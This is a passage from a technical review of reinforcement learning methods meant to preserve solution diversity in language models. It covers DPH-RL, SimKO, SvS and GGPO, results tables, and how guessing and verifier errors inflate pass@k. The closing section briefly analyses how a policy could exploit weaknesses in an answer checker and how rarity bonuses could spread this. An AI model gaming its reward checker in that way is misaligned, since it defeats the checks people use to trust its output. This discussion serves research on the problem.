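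Taken literally, the uniform target over texts is even worse. A page of random words followed by the right answer passes an answer checker, and such texts vastly outnumber sensible solutions. Training stays far from this target because it only reweights responses that the policy writes, and at τ = 0.2 it reweights them only weakly. The definition would matter more with a larger τ or much longer training.

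Uniqueness-Aware RL counts strategies, which fits the robustness argument better, but strategies have no sharp boundaries. Hu and colleagues list four human methods for an AIME 2025 problem about colouring the edges of a 2 × 2 grid. Three of them group the colourings by the number of red interior edges and add the same subtotals, 1 + 16 + 48 + 16 + 1 = 82. They differ mainly in whether they describe the edges as binary variables, named segments or pieces of a path. After training, the model found these three methods, whereas before it had found only one of the four.

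## Simpler alternatives, guessing and the limits of pass@k as a measure

The objectives in the previous sections change the reward or the way training divides credit among responses. Some researchers kept the right-or-wrong reward and changed another part of training, such as the KL penalty, the update on individual tokens or the set of training problems. Several of these methods raised pass@k about as much as the diversity objectives did. There is also some doubt about what a higher pass@k means, because varied guessing can raise it.

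### Rehearsing solutions from before training

The usual KL penalty, KL(policy ‖ reference), averages over the policy's own responses, so a method the policy stops using drops out of the average. Suppose a reference model solves a problem by algebra half the time and by enumeration the other half. As the policy's use of enumeration falls to zero, this penalty levels off at log 2 ≈ 0.69. The opposite direction, KL(reference ‖ policy), averages over the reference model's responses and grows without limit. Divergences that penalize this kind of omission are called mass-covering.

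Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, use mass-covering divergences in a method called DPH-RL, which they presented at ICLR 2026. Before training, they draw eight responses to every problem from the starting model. Problems with at least six correct responses (seven for the Qwen models) form a "near-perfect" set, and the method stores a correct response to each. The remaining problems get ordinary reinforcement learning with no KL penalty. On the near-perfect set there is no reward at all, only a penalty for losing the stored response:

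total loss = RL loss on the remaining problems + η × divergence on the near-perfect set

Reducing KL(reference ‖ policy) is the same as raising the policy's log-probability of the stored responses, which in effect trains the policy on its own old solutions.

A second version uses the gentler Jensen–Shannon divergence. Suppose the probability of a stored response has fallen to a fraction u of its original value. The KL version pulls it back up with a force of 1, whatever u is. By the paper's formula, the Jensen–Shannon version pulls with a force of (u/2) × log[(1 + u)/(2u)], which is 0.10 at u = 0.5 and 0.02 at u = 0.01. The Jensen–Shannon version therefore resists moderate forgetting but does little to restore a response that has almost disappeared.

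Kruszewski and colleagues warn that mass-covering divergences often leave probability on poor responses as well. DPH-RL limits this by storing only correct ones.

The main test trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries in SQL, using problems from the BIRD benchmark. Spider is a second benchmark with different databases. Each cell gives greedy accuracy (one attempt, always taking the most probable token) and then pass@16, in percent:

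| Training | BIRD | Spider |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 42.4 / 75.0 | 71.0 / 93.2 |
| GRPO | 58.5 / 67.7 | 73.0 / 80.6 |
| DAPO | 60.0 / 69.0 | 71.1 / 76.7 |
| Usual KL penalty | 60.0 / 71.8 | 71.0 / 80.6 |
| DPH-RL, KL(reference ‖ policy) | 60.4 / 71.6 | 77.4 / 85.7 |
| DPH-RL, Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 / 72.4 | 76.0 / 84.1 |
| Jensen–Shannon, rehearsing every problem | 57.4 / 76.6 | 71.8 / 90.3 |

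Both main versions of DPH-RL beat the starting model on BIRD at pass@8, the result Li and colleagues emphasise, but not at pass@16. The usual KL penalty did about as well as they did at pass@16, which is consistent with the high-KL control that He and colleagues ran in Lean. The mass-covering versions clearly beat it only on Spider. The one setting that beat the starting model's pass@16 on BIRD rehearsed a solution to every training problem, and its greedy accuracy was lower than GRPO's. The trade-off between greedy accuracy and pass@16 therefore remains, and the choice of problems to rehearse affects the balance between them.

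DPH-RL also removes easy problems from reinforcement learning, which might help by itself. A run with η = 0.01, which almost switches off rehearsal, gives a rough estimate of this effect. Its pass@16 was 68.1% on BIRD, slightly below DAPO's, and 80.8% on Spider, 4 points above DAPO's. The gain on BIRD evidently needs rehearsal, while more than half of the gain on Spider may come from excluding easy problems. These scores are probably slightly too high, because Li and colleagues ran each method three times and selected the model with the best pass@16 on BIRD itself.

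Results were better with OmniSQL-32B, a larger model already specialised in SQL. The Jensen–Shannon version raised its greedy accuracy on BIRD from 65.0% to 70.5% and its pass@16 from 79.8% to 81.9%, while GRPO lowered pass@16 to 78.8%. In mathematics, they averaged over seven benchmarks, with k between 8 and 64 depending on the benchmark. Each cell gives pass@1 and then pass@k, in percent:

| Model | Starting model | GRPO | DPH-RL, Jensen–Shannon |
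|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 20.0 / 55.1 | 20.9 / 51.8 | 22.1 / 54.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.3 / 65.4 | 41.4 / 67.7 | 42.3 / 70.7 |

Li and colleagues also gave mathematics problems to the Llama models they had trained only on SQL. Average pass@k was 60.4% before training. It fell to 52.4% after GRPO and 48.5% with the usual KL penalty, but was 60.2% with the Jensen–Shannon version. Rehearsing SQL solutions apparently protected the models' mathematical skills as well.

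### Keeping alternative tokens alive

In *SimKO*, Peng, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for the loss of variety in single tokens. At each step of a response, they recorded the probabilities of the policy's most likely next tokens. During GRPO training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the typical probability of the top token approached 1, while the second token's fell below 10⁻⁸ and the third's below 10⁻¹⁰.

SimKO corrects the update differently for correct and incorrect responses. Suppose the three leading candidates have probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. Per unit of advantage, the push on each candidate's score is:

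| Candidate | Probability | Correct response used the first, ordinary update | The same, SimKO with α = 0.1 | Incorrect response used the second, ordinary update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | +0.10 | +0.033 | +0.90 |
| Second | 0.08 | −0.08 | −0.047 | −0.92 |
| Third | 0.02 | −0.02 | +0.013 | +0.02 |

After a correct response, SimKO takes a share α of the credit for each sampled token and divides it evenly among the K most likely candidates. An unsampled candidate becomes more likely only if its probability is below α/K. Single-sample accuracy was highest at α = 0.01, which gives a threshold of about 0.3% when K = 3. SimKO thus keeps the probability of alternatives from falling to near zero without pushing the policy to spread probability evenly.

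The last column shows why penalizing incorrect responses can also reduce variety. When a penalty lowers the second candidate's probability, most of the lost probability goes to the first. SimKO therefore multiplies the penalty by a factor λ greater than 1 when the incorrect response used the top candidate.

The method applies both corrections only where the next token is very uncertain, because a solution can take different routes there. Applying them to every token lowered pass@1 from 43.4% to 34.1%. This is unsurprising because in the middle of a word or a calculation, the second most likely token is usually a mistake.

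Peng and colleagues averaged results over six mathematics benchmarks, with at least 256 responses to each problem. Each cell gives pass@1 and then pass@256, in percent:

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.8 / 76.4 | 26.6 / 76.4 | 14.2 / 68.9 |
| GRPO | 41.7 / 76.1 | 38.4 / 72.3 | 23.3 / 69.5 |
| Pass@k training | 39.8 / 80.1 | – | – |
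| Incorrect responses only | 39.5 / 80.3 | 35.2 / 72.8 | 22.5 / 69.7 |
| SimKO | 43.4 / 80.5 | 38.9 / 74.3 | 24.0 / 70.8 |

Zhou proposes testing such results by subtracting the base model's pass@256 from the trained model's. If the difference is negative, a gain in pass@1 does not count as a solution. SimKO passes this test on two of the three models, with differences of +4.1 and +1.9 points. It fails on Qwen2.5-7B, with a difference of −2.1 points, as did every other method tried on that model.

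The first column includes a direct comparison between SimKO and a diversity objective, the pass@k training of Chen and colleagues. SimKO matched its coverage and scored 3.6 points higher on single-sample accuracy. Both runs used the same starting model and training problems, but the main text gives no compute budget for either and no error bars. Peng and colleagues compared SimKO's settings on these benchmarks, which may have favoured their method. The result suggests that pass@k training is not needed to reach this level of coverage, though results from one model are weak evidence for a general ranking.

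The row for incorrect responses only shows a method that Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2025. It discards correct responses and makes incorrect ones less likely. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, its coverage was within 0.2 points of SimKO's, but the method fails when the policy rarely succeeds. On SynLogic, a set of logic puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B started with a pass@1 of 3.1%. This fell to 1.1% with the method but rose to 35.3% with GRPO and 34.7% with SimKO. At 128 attempts, SimKO solved 55.0% of the puzzles and GRPO solved 49.4%.

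### New problems from the policy's own solutions

Training for many passes over the same problems is one cause of lost coverage, so another remedy is to supply new problems. In *Beyond Pass@1*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) have the policy write them. Their method, SvS, takes the policy's correct solutions to problems it seldom solves and prompts it to write a different problem that each solution would fit. Suppose the original problem asks for the larger of two numbers whose sum is 20 and whose product is 96. From the solution, whose answer is 12, the policy might write a problem about the longer side of a rectangle with a perimeter of 40 and an area of 96.

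The new problem should have the same answer as the old one, so the known answer can serve as its label. The policy then trains on both problems. It also earns a reward for writing valid variants, so SvS partly changes the reward.

Like pass@k training, SvS directs more of the training towards hard problems, but it does this by adding new problems instead of using larger weights. Neither method can learn from a problem that the policy never solves. The new problems in SvS can also have wrong labels. If the policy changes the area to 84, the longer side is 14, and a checker that still uses 12 as the answer would reject every correct solution.

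### Gibbs-gap policy optimisation

A study from October 2026 reports a large gain in pass@32 without a diversity reward. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, were mainly trying to solve a different problem. In large training systems, an older copy of the policy often writes the responses, and correcting for the mismatch makes updates noisy. Their method, GGPO, starts from an adjusted reward for each response:

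R_i = r_i − β × log[π(y_i) / π_ref(y_i)]

The policy that best balances reward against the KL penalty multiplies the probability of every response by exp(r/β), up to a constant. For that policy, all adjusted rewards on a problem are equal. GGPO measures how far a group of m responses is from this condition:

loss = β × log(mean of exp(R_i/β)) − mean of R_i

The loss is zero only if all the R_i are equal, regardless of which policy generated the responses. Its gradient weights response i by q_i − 1/m, where q_i is exp(R_i/β) divided by the sum of exp(R_j/β) over all responses j in the group.

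Suppose two of the eight responses in a group are correct, and the policy has doubled the probability of the first relative to the reference model and left the second unchanged. With β = 0.01, nearly all of q goes to the correct responses, one third to the first and two thirds to the second. Their weights are +0.21 and +0.54, and each incorrect response gets −0.125. GRPO would give both correct responses the same weight.

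GGPO has no diversity reward, but its update still favours the correct response whose probability has grown least relative to the reference model, until all the correct responses have grown by the same factor. This pushes the correct responses towards their proportions under the reference model, whereas UCPO pushes them towards equal probabilities. GGPO's total weight on correct responses is also close to MaxRL's, at 0.875 when one response in eight is correct and 0.125 when seven are. It is therefore hard to count GGPO as evidence that special weighting is unnecessary.

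Zhang and Zhang trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 8,000 updates and tested it on five mathematics benchmarks. They compared GGPO with GRPO and with AGRO, an earlier method that minimises the variance of the same adjusted rewards. Pass@32 was 62.7% for the base model, 69.4% for the better of GRPO and AGRO, and 73.9% for GGPO. Pass@1, averaged over three training seeds, was 42.6% for GRPO, 45.1% for AGRO and 46.6% for GGPO, with standard deviations below 0.2 points. GGPO's pass@1 was close to the base model's pass@8 of 47.4%.

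The pass@32 figures come from one seed, and 32 responses per problem are too few to estimate pass@k at larger k. They show that a method with no diversity reward can improve on the base model at 32 attempts. They do not conflict with the crossings that Yue and colleagues found, since many of those appeared only at k above 32.

GGPO depended heavily on replacing the reference model with the current policy every 160 updates. With a fixed reference, pass@1 was only 33.0%. Refreshing GRPO's reference made almost no difference. The refresh also weakens the protection of rare solutions, because the method preserves the proportions of a recent policy and does not prevent slow losses across many refreshes.

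According to Zhang and Zhang, Moonshot AI used a related approach for Kimi 1.5 in 2025. Moonshot fitted the same condition with a squared error and also updated the reference during training. This objective rewards correct answers under a KL penalty and was not designed to preserve variety. The closest case of a commercial developer using an objective designed for variety on its own models is ByteDance's experiment with Seed1.5-VL-Small, but the experiment doesn't show that ByteDance uses pass@k training in its products.

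### Success by varied guessing

In mathematics, pass@k usually counts a problem as solved if any response ends in the right answer. Suppose a problem has ten plausible answers and a policy picks among them at random, with no sound reasoning. One guess succeeds 10% of the time. With 32 guesses, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.9³² ≈ 0.97

A second policy picks one of the ten answers for each problem and repeats it in every response. Averaged over many problems, its pass@1 is also 10%, and its pass@32 is no higher. The two policies differ by 87 points at pass@32, although neither can solve any of the problems. Ordinary training tends to turn the first kind of policy into the second, so some of the coverage lost in training may have come from guessing.

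How much this matters depends on the number of plausible answers and on k. For answers that are all equally likely, guessing succeeds this often:

| Plausible answers | 32 guesses | 256 guesses | 4,096 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 28% | 92% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 23% | 98% |

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, which corresponds to the last row. Real policies don't guess evenly, and a few steps of partial reasoning can greatly narrow the plausible answers. The MaxRL experiments used up to 4,096 responses per AIME 2025 problem, enough for even blind guessing to solve nearly all of them. Peng and colleagues found that pass@128 on BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, fell from 94.2% to 88.2% after GRPO, but this drop is weak evidence about reasoning because many BBH questions offer only a few options.

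Rewards for varied answers are the most exposed to this problem. On unsolved questions, the batch penalty of Song and colleagues raised the average number of different answers in a batch of eight by about half an answer. If ten answers were equally likely to be correct, that increase alone would raise the chance that a batch includes the correct one by about 6 percentage points. The penalty's gains at pass@32 were all smaller than that, so guessing could in principle explain them, but Song and colleagues did not test whether it does.

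Coverage gained by guessing is also of little use, because picking the right answer out of 32 guesses requires a checker that already has the answer. A test suite or proof assistant can check a program or proof that nobody has seen before, so higher coverage is worth more in those settings. SQL is in between, because the checker compares query results, and a wrong query can return the right result by coincidence.

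### Measures that demand more than one success

One response to guessing is to ask how reliably a model solves each problem. Dragoi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, define Cover@τ as the share of problems that a model solves with probability at least τ. Pass@k is a weighted average of this measure over all thresholds:

pass@k = ∫₀¹ Cover@τ × k(1 − τ)^(k−1) dτ

The weights are all equal at k = 1, but at k = 256 thresholds below 0.01 receive 92% of the weight. As k grows further, pass@k approaches the share of problems that the model has any chance of solving. That limit is almost meaningless for a language model, because sampling at ordinary randomness gives nearly every text some tiny probability.

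Cover@τ can separate models that pass@k ranks the same way at every k. Suppose model A solves every problem half the time, while model B solves half the problems 90% of the time and never solves the others:

| | pass@1 | pass@8 | Cover@0.4 | Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 99.6% | 100% | 0% |
| Model B | 45% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Model A has a higher pass@k than model B for every k, but someone who needs dependable answers to particular kinds of problem would choose B. Dragoi and colleagues prove that a model that is ahead at every threshold is also ahead on pass@k.

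A Cover@τ threshold of 0.2 would give a score of zero to the random guesser with ten answers, but also to a model that finds a sound but difficult proof once in a hundred attempts. Such rare successes are the reason for measuring pass@k at large k. Cover@τ at a high threshold therefore measures reliability, on which ordinary training should do well, and cannot show whether training has lost rare solutions. It also fails to exclude guesses that often succeed, such as a coin toss on a yes-or-no question.

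Wen and colleagues' CoT-Pass@K deals with guessing more directly. It needs only one successful sample, but that sample must have sound reasoning as well as a correct answer. The language model that judges the reasoning may be least reliable on the unusual solutions that a diversity objective is supposed to produce. Even so, scoring DARLING or UCPO this way would show how much of their coverage comes from sound reasoning.

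### Verifier errors among rare responses

During training, a lucky guess earns the same reward as a real solution. Suppose the checker accepts every sound response and also 2% of unsound ones. The share of accepted responses that are unsound depends strongly on how hard the problem is:

| Sound responses | Unsound share of accepted responses |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 5% | 28% |
| 1% | 66% |
| 0.1% | 95% |

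An objective that gives hard problems more weight also gives these errors more weight. Suppose a training set has equal numbers of problems from the first and third rows, and credit is the chance of acceptance times the problem's weight. Ordinary mean-reward training weights the problems equally, so unsound responses receive about 6% of the credit. With pass@8 weights they receive about 58%, because the easy problems, where acceptance is reliable, get very little weight.

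Rewards for rarity within a single problem can add to this. Uniqueness-Aware RL, for example, would do so if flawed solutions formed small clusters. A policy may also generate text that exploits a weakness in the checker. Such text is rare at first, so a bonus for rare accepted responses would make it spread faster.

The evidence on how much this matters is indirect. Pass@k fell both when Li, Shan and colleagues replaced the verifier with majority votes and when Chen and colleagues marked some incorrect responses as correct. Neither experiment compares ordinary and diversity objectives by how many unsound solutions they reinforce. That would require training a model with each objective, using the same answer checker, and then reading the accepted responses to the hardest problems.
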